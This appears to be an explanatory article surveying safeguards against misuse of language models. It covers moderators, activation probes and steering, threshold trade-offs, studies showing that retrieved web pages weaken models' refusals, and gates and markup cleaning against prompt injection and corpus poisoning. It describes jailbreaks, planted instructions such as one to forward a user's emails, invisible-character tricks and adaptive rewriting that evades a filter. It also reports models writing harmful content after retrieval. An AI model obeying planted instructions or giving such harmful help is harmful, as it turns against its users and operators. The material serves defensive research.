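# Retrieval filters, language-model moderators and interpretability-based safeguards against the misuse of language models

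## What these safeguards are and where they act

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer assistants built on these models to the public, and a small share of users want help with something harmful, such as breaking into a network or making a weapon. *Misuse* is a person's use of a model to cause harm. A *safeguard* is any measure a developer adds to a deployed model to prevent harmful output.

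Developers start by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Three other kinds of safeguard act outside or inside the trained model. Retrieval filters screen the documents and web pages that an assistant fetches before it answers. Moderators, also called guard models, are separate language models that check the main model's inputs or outputs. Interpretability-based safeguards use the main model's internal computations to detect a harmful request or to change the answer while the model is producing it.

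### The path of a request

A student might ask an assistant how attackers got into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) uses nearly this question as an example of a harmless request that looks like an attack, which makes it a good one to follow.

Software splits the student's question into *tokens* (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and joins them to the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. A moderator can then check the question against a *policy* (the written rules that say which content it must flag) and return a verdict before the main model runs.

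The assistant may then search the web. *Retrieval* means fetching documents or web pages and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Each fetched page, or piece of a page, is a *passage*. A retrieval filter acts after a passage is fetched and before it enters the model's input, and can drop the passage, remove part of it or let it through. A passage can do harm in two ways. It may contain dangerous detail that the model would not have supplied from memory, or it may contain instructions planted to make the model act against its user or operator, which is called *prompt injection*. The model receives the question and the passages as one sequence of tokens, with no guarantee that it will treat the passages only as information and not as instructions to follow.

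The model then processes the text through many layers, each of which calculates a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the *activations*. They hold the model's working information about the text, which often includes whether the text is about attacking a computer or defending one. A *probe* is a small classifier that developers train on activations from examples already labelled harmful or harmless. Given new activations, it returns a score. Probes add little computation because the main model has to compute its activations anyway. Running a second language model on every exchange is much more expensive, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that it could double the bill if that model were as capable as the first.

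*Steering* acts in the same place as a probe, but changes the activations instead of only measuring them. While the model runs, software adds to or subtracts from the activation vectors to push the answer towards, for example, a refusal. Steering alters the answer directly, without classifying the request, though a developer can also apply it only when a classifier raises a flag.

The model produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token goes back into the input and produces its own activations, so a probe can keep scoring as the answer grows. A moderator can also read the output and judge what the model actually wrote, which a check on the question cannot do. This helps when an alarming question gets a harmless history lesson or a bland question gets a dangerous recipe. If the student sees words as the model produces them, the moderator must judge an incomplete answer and may stop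 it when half is already on the screen. The system can avoid this by holding the answer back until the moderator has finished, but then the student has to wait.

### What can follow a flag

A classifier only scores or labels its input, and the company running the assistant decides what happens next. The mildest response is to log the result, and the most familiar is to refuse the request or cut off the answer midway.

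A newer option is to send the flagged request to a less capable model, which is the default setting that Anthropic describes on its support pages for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model themselves. The fallback presumably limits an attacker to what the weaker model could tell him, while still giving a decent answer to a student whose question about the Equifax breach was flagged by mistake.

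A block by a classifier and a refusal by the model look much the same from the outside. Anthropic's programming interface gives both the same stop reason, "refusal", and Anthropic tells developers to check a separate category field to learn which classifier was responsible. Anyone who measures these systems by counting refusals will therefore count two different safeguards together.

Other consequences come later and apply to the user's account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "offline detection and threat disruption" as a separate layer, after trained refusals and classifiers. This review is too slow to stop a particular answer, but a reviewer can look across weeks of conversations, and questions that each seem innocent may look very different together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies frequently disable accounts that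 they find engaging in criminal activity. It also warns that enforcement can hinder useful safety research, because people who test models for weaknesses send the kind of message that gets an account closed.

### Why refusal training is not enough

It would be simpler to build one model that reliably refused harmful requests, and developers try to. They train models on human ratings of their answers and use adversarial training, which means constructing attacks on the model and then training it to handle them properly. Bengio and colleagues explain that adversarial training needs specific examples of failure, so developers keep patching the failures they know about while attackers look for others.

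A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. It may involve rewording the request, hiding it inside something else, or spreading it over several innocent-looking parts. Bengio and colleagues cite one public effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Kramár and colleagues begin their case for monitoring by saying that current techniques for training models to reject harmful queries are not robust enough to rely on alone.

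Developers also add safeguards beyond refusal training because this training teaches a model when to withhold knowledge but generally doesn't remove that knowledge. A model that can explain to a network administrator how an intrusion worked can, in principle, explain it to an intruder. Whether it does depends on how it interprets the situation, which the user can influence. A separate classifier has a narrower job, and developers can retrain it in response to a new jailbreak without changing the main model.

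This approach is called *defence in depth*, the use of several independent safeguards so that when one fails another may still work. If refusal training lets through one harmful request in ten, a moderator also misses one in ten, and the two fail on unrelated requests, together they let through one in a hundred. But their failures may be related. A disguise that gets past the main model may also get past a moderator, particularly if both are language models trained on similar text, and in the worst case the second layer adds nothing against that disguise. This is a large part of the reason to mix kinds of safeguard, since a probe on activations and a moderator reading words at least use different evidence. Adding layers can also block more harmless requests. If two layers each wrongly stop one harmless request in 2,000, and they stop different ones, together they stop about one in 1,000.

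Official reports now treat layering safeguards as the normal approach. The second 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* described developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails. Bengio and colleagues repeat the advice in the 2026 edition and add that attackers still succeed at a high rate. They also say that interpretability techniques have seen little use in production systems, but this was already becoming outdated. Kramár and colleagues had reported a month earlier that probes were running in the public versions of Gemini, and OpenAI has since added activation classifiers to its own safeguards. The July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more pessimistic. Its central warning is that safeguards in general cannot keep pace with AI's growing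 capabilities.

### Who is on the other side

How well a safeguard works depends a great deal on who is trying to get past it.

Some people type a harmful request in plain words, perhaps out of curiosity or anger, and give up or go elsewhere when the assistant declines. Refusal training and a competent moderator handle most of these requests, and a fixed list of harmful prompts is a fair way to test whether they do.

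Other users treat each refusal as information, change something and try again. Skilled ones work out what kind of classifier they face and design their prompts around it. Researchers call this an *adaptive attack*. A *universal jailbreak*, one prompting strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, is especially valuable to attackers because thousands of people can copy it once one person finds it. Testing a safeguard on a fixed list of prompts reveals very little about how well it will stop such users, so developers rely on *red-teaming*, in which people or programs with permission try to defeat the safeguard to measure how well it works. Some developers also try to make searching for jailbreaks expensive. Anthropic charges for certain blocked requests even when the model has produced no output, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charges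 apply to biology and two other categories, where Anthropic says it wrongly blocks harmless requests least often.

A third party can also plant text in a web page or document and wait for an assistant to fetch it. This person never talks to the assistant and has no account there to close. The user is usually innocent and may well be the victim. Because the user's question is harmless, a moderator that reads only the question will miss the attack. The defence has to examine the fetched passage or monitor what the model does after reading it.

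### Rare harm and false alarms

Most classifiers return a score and flag an item when its score is above a *threshold*, which somebody has to choose. That choice affects the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items that the safeguard flags, and the *false negative rate*, the share of harmful items that it misses. The chance that a flagged item is harmful depends on both rates and on how common harmful items are.

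Take 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 90 of the 100, so its false negative rate is 10%. It wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, or one harmless exchange in 2,000, which sounds excellent. But there are 999,900 harmless exchanges, and 0.05% of them is about 500. The classifier has raised some 590 flags, and 90 of them are right:

90 / (90 + 500) ≈ 15%

About 85% of the people the classifier stops have done nothing wrong. On a test set of 1,000 items, half of them harmful, the same classifier catches 450 harmful items and wrongly flags an average of 0.25 harmless ones, so more than 99.9% of its flags are right. The results differ only because harmful items are much more common in the test set. A developer who read only the test result and closed accounts after a single flag would mostly be closing the wrong ones.

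Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the classifier just described, and the other two rows show invented but plausible figures for the same classifier at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 97 | about 5,000 (0.5%) | about 2% |
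| Middle | 90 | about 500 (0.05%) | about 15% |
| Higher | 70 | about 50 (0.005%) | about 58% |

Moving from the threshold in the middle row to the lower one catches seven more harmful exchanges but raises 4,500 more false alarms. That might be worthwhile if the harm is help with a biological weapon, but it plainly is not for rude jokes. It also depends on what happens after a flag. If the exchange goes to a slower and more accurate classifier, a setup called a *cascade*, then 5,000 false alarms in a million add a modest load. If the flag ends the conversation, it wrongly cuts off and annoys 5,000 people.

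Developers make such judgements when they choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues weighted the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the rate of false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks, like the one about Equifax. A threshold chosen in testing can still perform badly in use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that a developer with a strict limit on false alarms needs scores that match the real frequency of harm. It also argues that the usual benchmark measures, which reward a classifier for ranking harmful items above harmless ones, can substantially overstate the classifier's practical usefulness.

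If a user sends 20 different versions of a harmful request, a classifier that catches each version with 90% probability, independently, catches all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). That is a poor defence if each exchange is judged alone. But the user's account will have collected 18 flags on average, while a typical harmless user who sends 20 messages has about a 1% chance of collecting even one. Account review can therefore catch much of what single verdicts miss. It works less well for people whose harmless work closely resembles an attack. A security tester who asks about intrusions all day will collect several false flags, because the classifier's mistakes cluster in her subject, and her account may look much like the attacker's to a reviewer.

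## How retrieved pages change a model's answers to harmful requests

Even a retrieval filter that kept out every harmful page, such as one with instructions for a weapon, might not keep a model refusing harmful requests. Three groups of researchers have tested models that refused such requests before they could search, using genuine pages in which nobody had planted anything. The models often refused less once they had search, though the drop in refusals varied a great deal from one model to the next.

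### Unsafe answers from safe documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents that software has just fetched. Each model answered first from memory and then with five paragraphs of English Wikipedia in its input. A search program picked the paragraphs from some 20 million by matching their words against the question. One version of the instructions told the model to use only the documents and another let it add its own knowledge, but the results were almost the same. Llama Guard 2, Meta's moderator model, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

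Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions from memory and to 9.2% with retrieval. It gave unsafe answers in only 7 of the 16 categories of harm from memory, but in all 16 with Wikipedia in its input.

Wikipedia explains how some dangerous things work, so its paragraphs could themselves be a source of harmful answers. An and colleagues had two language models look for such answers, and counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if both models found a harmful answer somewhere in it. By this count, 94.7% of the sets were safe. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the researchers required both models to agree and then removed false alarms by hand, and both steps make a set more likely to be counted as safe.

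These figures allow a rough estimate of what a perfect page filter would have achieved. The last column of the table below gives the rate of unsafe answers when all five paragraphs were safe. The column before it is a weighted average of that rate and the rate for unsafe sets, with weights of 94.7% and 5.3%.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no retrieval | With retrieval, no filter | With retrieval, perfect filter |
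|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% |

For most of these models, the filter would have prevented only a small share of the unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 31.5% of the time when its input included an unsafe paragraph. But such paragraphs were rare, so most of the unsafe answers came from the 94.7% of sets without one.

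Gemma-7B looks like a safe exception because it was poor at using documents in general. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions along with documents that contained the answers, it refused 22.2% of the questions and answered only 42.5% correctly.

Harmless documents can lead a model to give a harmful answer. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to write a guide to escaping the police in a car chase when it had no retrieved documents, but wrote the guide after a search supplied five harmless paragraphs, most of them about car chases and one about Spitfire pilots. Most of the guide's points did not appear in the paragraphs. The one that did was a fact about police tracking devices, which the model turned into advice for the driver. An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not match the task of summarising sources, so a model doing this task treats the topic as permitted and draws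 on whatever it knows.

A single document was enough to change behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) likewise reports a significant effect from one retrieved document. The effect persisted when better search software found 49.7% of the needed documents instead of 16.8%. Retrieval did not significantly change the safety of the one model tested on 250 harmless prompts.

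Retrieval did hinder one kind of attack. An and colleagues ran two automated methods that search for a string of text that makes the model answer a harmful question when added to it. Strings found without retrieval mostly failed once retrieval was on. Strings found with documents in the input worked more often, but adding them to the question also changed which documents the search returned, which made many of the attacks fail. A developer who red-teams a model without search therefore learns rather little about how it behaves with search, when it answers more plainly worded harmful questions than the test suggested and fewer with these strings added.

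### Taking away the page with the answer

An and colleagues let a search program choose the documents, so they could not vary one property of a document while holding the others constant. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) instead gave the documents to the model directly. They had a language model read Wikipedia articles and write harmful questions that the articles could answer, then used 346 of these questions, covering 20 kinds of harm. They put every question to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the topic that did not contain the answer, and with random documents on subjects like botanical gardens.

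The table shows how often each model's answer matched the harmful answer in the article. High accuracy is bad here.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | On-topic documents without it | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
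| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These results are much more encouraging for page filters. Removing the page that contains the answer lowers Ministral's rate from 90.7% to 18.8%, which is below its 26.0% with no documents. Only Phi and Qwen remain above their no-document rates, and only slightly.

Part of the fall, however, has little to do with safety. The models were told to answer only from the documents supplied, so a model that follows this instruction will decline when it can't find the answer there. Indira Saravanan and Fraser give the example of asking about a way to cause fatal car accidents. Without documents, Phi-4 refused because such acts were harmful. With random documents, it replied that the material was about gardening and did not mention the subject. Both replies count as refusals, but the gardening reply gives a user good reason to look for better documents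 and try again.

The researchers measured harm separately from accuracy. Three moderators (Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and Allen AI's WildGuard) classified every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two of them flagged it. Harmfulness came out lower than accuracy. Some accurate answers described past events or nonviolent crimes in a way the moderators didn't flag, though the researchers thought they probably should have. Others gave the technique in detail under a note that it was for educational purposes only. A harmful answer can also score low on accuracy, since a model may write something dangerous that isn't in the reference answer.

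The moderators often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. Differences in coverage explain some of the disagreement. ShieldGemma applied four policies, none of them about fraud, and flagged 0.2% of the answers to questions about fraud and scams, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%. But ShieldGemma flagged more answers about chemical weapons than either of the others. The accuracy scores are more reliable, because the language model that assigned them agreed with human annotators on 95 or 96 of 100 answers.

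Every model's responses were judged most harmful when the input contained the answer to the request and least harmful when it contained random documents, so a long input does not by itself weaken refusal. With on-topic documents, judged harm for Gemma, Llama and Ministral was about the same as without documents, or lower. It was slightly higher for Phi, though still low, and clearly higher for Qwen. In one case, Qwen's response stated that the on-topic documents lacked the information about dispersing a chemical agent but then listed the steps, whereas with random documents it ended after the same statement.

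### Pages that warn against the act

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, used pages from the open web instead of encyclopedia articles. They searched for pages related to each of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection. GPT-4 scored every page from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and from 1 to 5 for *stance*, where 1 means that the page opposes the act and 5 means that it supplies exactly what was requested. For each request, the researchers kept at most one page at each level of stance, and only pages with a relevance of at least 3. The resulting collection, HarmURLBench, contains 1,405 pages.

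Eight open models then received prompts that gave a page's address and asked them to fetch the page and use its content to carry out the harmful request. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.66 with a page, across all five levels of stance, and the share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% to 47.1%.

Even pages that argued against the act made the answers more harmful, with an average already at 2.25. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had refused to write a Wikipedia passage asserting a claim of genocide in the Donbas. After fetching a fact-checking article that refuted the claim, it wrote the passage and included citations that do not appear in the article.

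The 25% increase that Nawal and colleagues report in their abstract is the rise in the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, which does not directly measure how many more requests the models answered. The scale starts at 1, so a model that refused everything would still score 1, and measured from that floor the same rise is 56%. Most of the rise came from the four Qwen models among the eight tested, whose scores rose by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.20 for the other four.

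For all four Qwen models, the rise reported in one part of the paper is also above the entire 95% confidence interval given in another, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The midpoints of the eight intervals average about 0.26, a little over half the headline rise of 0.45. Five of the intervals lie above zero, so the effect looks real, but its size is doubtful.

When the researchers excluded requests about copyright, six commercial models also scored higher with warning pages than without. The rise was less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

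The scores at the other levels of stance matter more for a page filter. They were 2.73 for pages that discuss the act without helping, 2.71 at each of the next two levels, and 2.91 for pages that supply everything. Removing every page at the two most harmful levels would lower the average score only from 2.66 to about 2.56.

The harmful content seems to come mostly from the model's own memory. Nawal and colleagues examined cases where a warning page had raised the score of two Qwen models. Nearly 90% of the three-word sequences in those answers did not occur on the page. They then measured the probability that an answer would open with a word typical of refusals. For the 7B model, this was 83% with no page and 18% with the warning page. When they replaced the page's words for the dangerous subject with neutral ones but kept its warnings, the probability rose to 65%. With an unrelated page,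 it was 77%. Most of the drop therefore comes from the page's subject, which a warning brings up just as instructions do.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) examines the related question of which parts of an assistant's input weaken refusal. It measures the strength of an input along the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests.

### Fetching and answering in one step

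The way a page reaches the model also affects its answers. When Nawal and colleagues pasted the same text into the prompt, the average score was 2.47, against 2.66 when the model fetched the page itself. They then split the task into two messages, the first asking the model only to fetch the page and the second making the harmful request. This lowered the average to 2.44, and scores fell for seven of the eight models.

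Their explanation is that a model that has fetched a page to carry out a harmful request has already begun to comply, and is less likely to stop. They call this *commitment bias*. Another possible explanation is that an extra message gives the model another chance to refuse. To test this, they put a friendly exchange before the usual combined request, which produced only about a third of the improvement.

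Splitting the task doesn't seem to make models less useful. On 94 trivia questions, it raised average accuracy across seven models from 69% to 85%. But it doesn't always reduce compliance with harmful requests. With warning pages, DeepSeek-V3 complied with 32.7% of harmful requests when the task was split and 23.1% when it was not. A developer could build the split into an assistant by having software fetch any linked page before the model sees the rest of the message. This is harder when the model chooses its own searches, because the request then determines what it fetches.

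### How far the studies conflict

The accuracy figures from Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest that removing the page with the answer largely solves the problem, but the other two studies suggest that harmless, relevant pages also weaken refusal. Saravanan and Fraser tested three of the same models as Nawal and colleagues, so these two experiments can be compared more closely.

| Model | Accuracy on harmful questions: no documents, then on-topic documents | Harm score: no page, then warning page, then page that discusses the act without helping |
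|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7%, 8.7% | 2.02, 1.97, 2.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4%, 4.3% | 1.76, 1.93, 2.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9%, 17.3% | 1.97, 2.90, 3.62 |

Qwen is the vulnerable model in both experiments. Its accuracy barely changes, but its judged harm rises. Warning pages do not make Gemma worse, and the small rise for Llama could be chance. The choice of models therefore explains some of the conflict, but not all of it, because the pages most similar to the on-topic documents are those that discuss an act without helping, and these did raise the scores of Gemma and Llama.

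An and colleagues told the models to use only the documents, in nearly the same words as Indira Saravanan and Fraser, so the wording of the prompts can't explain why their results differ. It may explain part of the difference between An and colleagues' result and that of Nawal and colleagues, whose prompts asked for an answer based on the page but didn't forbid the model to add what it knew.

The choice of questions probably matters more. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ask for particular facts from particular articles and leave out requests to write harmful material. A model that hasn't learned a fact can't supply it, even if it doesn't refuse. The other two collections include many requests for a guide, a speech or a threat, which a model can write from general knowledge once it stops refusing. A five-point scale also records partial compliance that a yes-or-no verdict may miss.

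"On-topic" documents also vary in how closely they match the question. For a question about an improvised incendiary device, Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied articles on non-lethal weapons, a rocket launcher and a mortar. A search engine would likely have found closer matches. Nawal and colleagues found that the effect disappears with irrelevant pages, where the average score was 1.72, so loosely related pages may well have a weak effect. However, Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked that their on-topic documents did not answer the question even in part. Some of the "safe" paragraphs in the experiment by An and colleagues may have given partial help that their judges missed, which would exaggerate the danger of harmless pages.

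Nobody has yet run the same questions and documents through all three procedures, so how much each difference between them matters is guesswork. Removing pages that contain the answer seems worth doing, particularly for facts the model doesn't know, but a developer would have to test the particular model to learn how much risk remains.

### What the tested defences caught

A real page filter also makes many mistakes. Nawal and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 classify each page without seeing the request. It flagged only 39.4% of the pages that supply what the harmful request asks for, so most of them would have reached the model. It would also have blocked 18.8% of the pages that oppose the act.

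Checking the answer worked much better. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after Llama Guard 3 screened the answers. (The unfiltered rates differ slightly from those in the researchers' main comparison.)

| How the page reached the model | Success before the filter | Success after the filter | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
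| Text pasted into the prompt | 37.9% | 5.0% | 14–18% |
| Fetched in the same step as the request | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |
| Fetched in an earlier step | 38.1% | 4.3% | 15–19% |

The filter shrank the gap between the success rates with and without a fetched page from almost 22 percentage points to 1.5, although Nawal and colleagues stress that the remaining rate with a page, 5.1%, is still 42% higher than the 3.6% without one. The larger worry is that false positives roughly tripled when the model fetched a page, perhaps because an acceptable answer that discusses a dangerous page looks more like a harmful one. But all of these answers were replies to harmful requests, so the figures don't measure how often the filter would interrupt ordinary users.

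Showing the moderator the page along with the request made it miss more harmful requests, even though this seems sensible because the trouble comes from their combination. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests when it saw them alone and 86.1% when it also saw the page. It flagged none of 488 harmless pairs of request and page. When the researchers replaced each harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the page, it flagged 35.0% of the pairs. About half of those pages argue against the act, and an assistant ought to summarise them. But the moderator also passed 58% of the pages that supply what a harmful request would ask for, and a user could obtain their content by asking for a summary.

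Two common ways of shortening pages helped less. In tests on six models, harmful requests succeeded 22.2% of the time without a page and 46.9% with a full one. Replacing the full page with a 400-word summary lowered the success rate to 38.9%, while giving the model only the five most relevant extracts lowered it to 45.4%. The small effect of extracts makes sense if relevance is the trigger, because the software picks them for their closeness to the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues did not test adding safety reminders to the instructions, but they cite *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* as finding that this does not reliably help.

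A model can also refuse a harmful request before it fetches any pages. When models were told to consult the web for harmful requests and given an optional fetching tool, o4-mini used the tool for 1.4% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and Qwen2.5-3B for 85.1%. If a model rarely fetches pages for such requests, their content has few chances to weaken its refusals.

### Blocking whole sites or subjects

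Blocking a list of websites takes less work than classifying every page, but these experiments suggest it would miss much of the harmful content. All the harmful answers that Indira Saravanan and Fraser collected came from Wikipedia, which few developers would want to block. Their full collection has 987 questions, 304 of them about explosives. Pages on a single site can also take very different stances. Nawal and colleagues used one set of five pages about an illegal drug in which three pages came from the same discussion site and had stance scores of 2, 4 and 5.

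Blocking pages by subject addresses the cause more directly, because a page about explosives raises the risk whether it explains them or warns against them. A filter that blocked both kinds of page would remove the trigger as well as the instructions. A developer could limit the block to the subjects where pages do the most harm. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, fetching a page raised scores most for cybercrime, by 1.50 points, and by only 0.40 for harassment. The rise was smallest for copyright, at 0.16, because the models often reproduced protected text from memory without a page. Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw the largest increases in technical subjects such as radiological weapons, explosives and drugs, where a document is more likely to supply something the model lacks.

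Blocking pages on harmful topics also hurts people with good reasons to ask, because they need relevant search results too. A student who wants to know how attackers got into Equifax needs pages about that intrusion, and a strict block on cybercrime would leave her with only what the model learned in training. The developer could apply the block only when the request looks harmful, but a system that can recognise a harmful request can refuse it without searching. Filtering is harder when a harmless-looking request is for a page that contains dangerous detail, because the filter then has to judge the page by its content alone.

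## Screening retrieved passages for planted instructions and false content

Some people write pages for an assistant to find, intending to change its answer or make it act on their behalf. When genuine pages weaken a model's refusals, they do so by accident.

One attack, prompt injection, plants an instruction in a page that the assistant retrieves. Suppose a recipe site contains a line, invisible to human readers, telling any AI to end its answer with "pineapple". When a user asks for a pancake recipe, the assistant fetches the page and ends its answer with "pineapple". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives a more harmful example, an instruction to forward the user's emails to the attacker.

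*Corpus poisoning* plants false evidence rather than instructions. For example, a prankster might publish several pages saying that a town's clock tower dates from 1910, when it dates from 1890, and the assistant repeats the wrong year. These pages contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions will pass them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one method, PoisonedRAG, that added five passages per question to a collection and got the attacker's answer 97% of the time on a standard set of questions.

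### Questions put to each passage

Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, tested a filter, which they call a gate, between the search program and the model that writes the answer. The gate runs on a *decision model*, which takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and scores each answer without generating any text. The best decision model they tested, Kev-4B, is free to download, and they used it without further training.

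The gate scores each passage on whether it instructs an AI, whether it is filler or designed to mislead, and whether it is relevant to the user's question. The relevance score has no effect yet, as the researchers are saving it for later work on ranking. If the instruction score is above 0.5 or the misleading score is above 0.95, the software drops the passage. If the instruction score is between 0.35 and 0.5, the passage stays, but the model answers under a more cautious prompt with an instruction to add a citation after every sentence, though nothing checks these citations.

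For the injection test, the researchers built web pages from 1,000 Reddit question threads. Each page had a clean version and an attack version. The attack version contained a harmless instruction, such as to insert a marker word or switch language, in one of nine places, some visible and some hidden. They added 300 harmless pages with instructions for human readers and thousands of other pages. A search program passed the best five passages to Llama-3.1-8B, whose prompt already told it not to follow instructions in the documents. The success rates below are shares of the 986 questions for which the search returned the attack page.

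| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless instruction pages dropped | Clean questions that got a responsive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt only | 27.9% | – | 87.3% |
| Page cleaning and citation prompt | 13.6% | – | 85.6% |
| Gate alone, threshold 0.5 | 16.8% | 2.2% | 89.2% |
| Gate alone, threshold 0.35 | 10.2% | 27.4% | 89.3% |
| Cleaning, citation prompt and gate at 0.5 | 5.7% | 2.2% | 86.2% |
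| Cleaning, citation prompt and gate at 0.35 | 2.9% | 27.4% | 85.8% |
| Cleaning, citation prompt and a 70B model as judge | 0.4% | 18.3% | 86.6% |

At the 0.5 threshold, the gate more than halves the attacks that get past the cleaning. But the false positive rate of 2.2% is based on only 4 pages out of 186, and all 186 came from eight templates, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 halves the remaining attacks again but also drops more than a quarter of the harmless instruction pages. This loss hardly affects the last column because the test questions were about forum threads, but it would matter more to a user looking for instructions to assemble a wardrobe.

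The cautious prompt seems to contribute very little. Cleaning alone reduced the success rate to 13.1%, and the rate was 13.6% with the request for citations added.

Large models recognise attacks better but are slower and more expensive. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random attack passage scores higher than a random non-attack passage. It was 0.94 for Kev and above 0.99 for two large language models acting as judges. Kev took 76 milliseconds per passage and cost about $0.015 per 1,000 passages, roughly a tenth of the judges' cost. The judges also gave scores of almost exactly 0 or 1 in at least 95% of cases, which leaves a developer little room to adjust the threshold. The 70B judge repeated the planted marker in 146 of its 1,529 replies about attack pages, so a judge that writes text can pass on some of the content it is meant to stop.

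Ghadamyari and Habibi also gave an attacking model the gate's score and the assistant's answer after each attempt, and let it rewrite the instruction up to eight times on each of 200 pages. Every page ended with a score below 0.35, low enough to pass. But only 3.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 6.5% for the original instructions, apparently because rewording the instructions so that they no longer addressed an AI also made the assistant less likely to follow them. This is encouraging, though eight attempts by one open model is a mild test.

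### False pages and where the gate sits

To test false content, the researchers took 200 questions with ten genuine passages each and added to each set 20 clickbait pages written by a language model. Without a gate to screen the passages, accuracy fell from 84% to 28%. The clickbait pages made up two thirds of the collection but 92% of the top ten results, because the search program ranked them above the genuine passages.

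Filtering the top ten passages removed nearly all the fakes but left an average of 0.8 passages per question. Accuracy was 23%, no better than without a gate. When the gate screened all thirty candidates before the search program chose its ten, accuracy returned to 83%. This requires three times as many checks, but they still cost the developer very little at Kev's prices.

The fakes in this test were all clickbait from the same model, so the gate probably detected their style more than their falsehood. A short, sober page that gives 1910 as the date of the clock tower lacks that style, and nothing in its wording shows that the year is wrong.

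### Cleaning the markup

A web page's code can contain text that readers never see but that software extracts along with the rest. Before the page's text reaches the assistant, a cleaning program deletes hidden elements, removes every tag that is not on an approved list, converts unusual characters to their standard forms and strips out invisible ones.

Guo and Wei, in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), combined cleaning with citation prompts and cut successful attacks from about a quarter of questions to under 5%. They did not release their pages, and when Ghadamyari and Habibi tested the same measures on a similar collection they had built, attacks still succeeded on 13.6% of questions. Hidden instructions almost always failed in this second test, but visible ones succeeded 42% of the time, barely less than the 43% without cleaning.

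Cleaning made one kind of attack more successful. Invisible characters scattered through an instruction normally garble it for the assistant as well, and only 1% of these attacks succeeded without a defence. Cleaning removed the characters and made the instruction readable again, which raised the success rate to 32%. Adding the citation prompt raised it to 39%, and adding the gate as well lowered it to 7%. A developer should therefore clean the copy that goes to the assistant but give the gate the original, since the gate also detected attacks better from a page's code than from its plain text.

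### Classifiers trained on injections

A developer can also train a small classifier on many examples of injected and ordinary text, instead of putting questions to a general decision model. The best known is Meta's Prompt Guard, which scores each piece of text. *MUZZLE* (2026) reports that both versions of Prompt Guard and several similar classifiers did poorly on browser pages containing injections from an automated attacker. A classifier can easily miss one short instruction in a long page full of menus, buttons and legitimate instructions.

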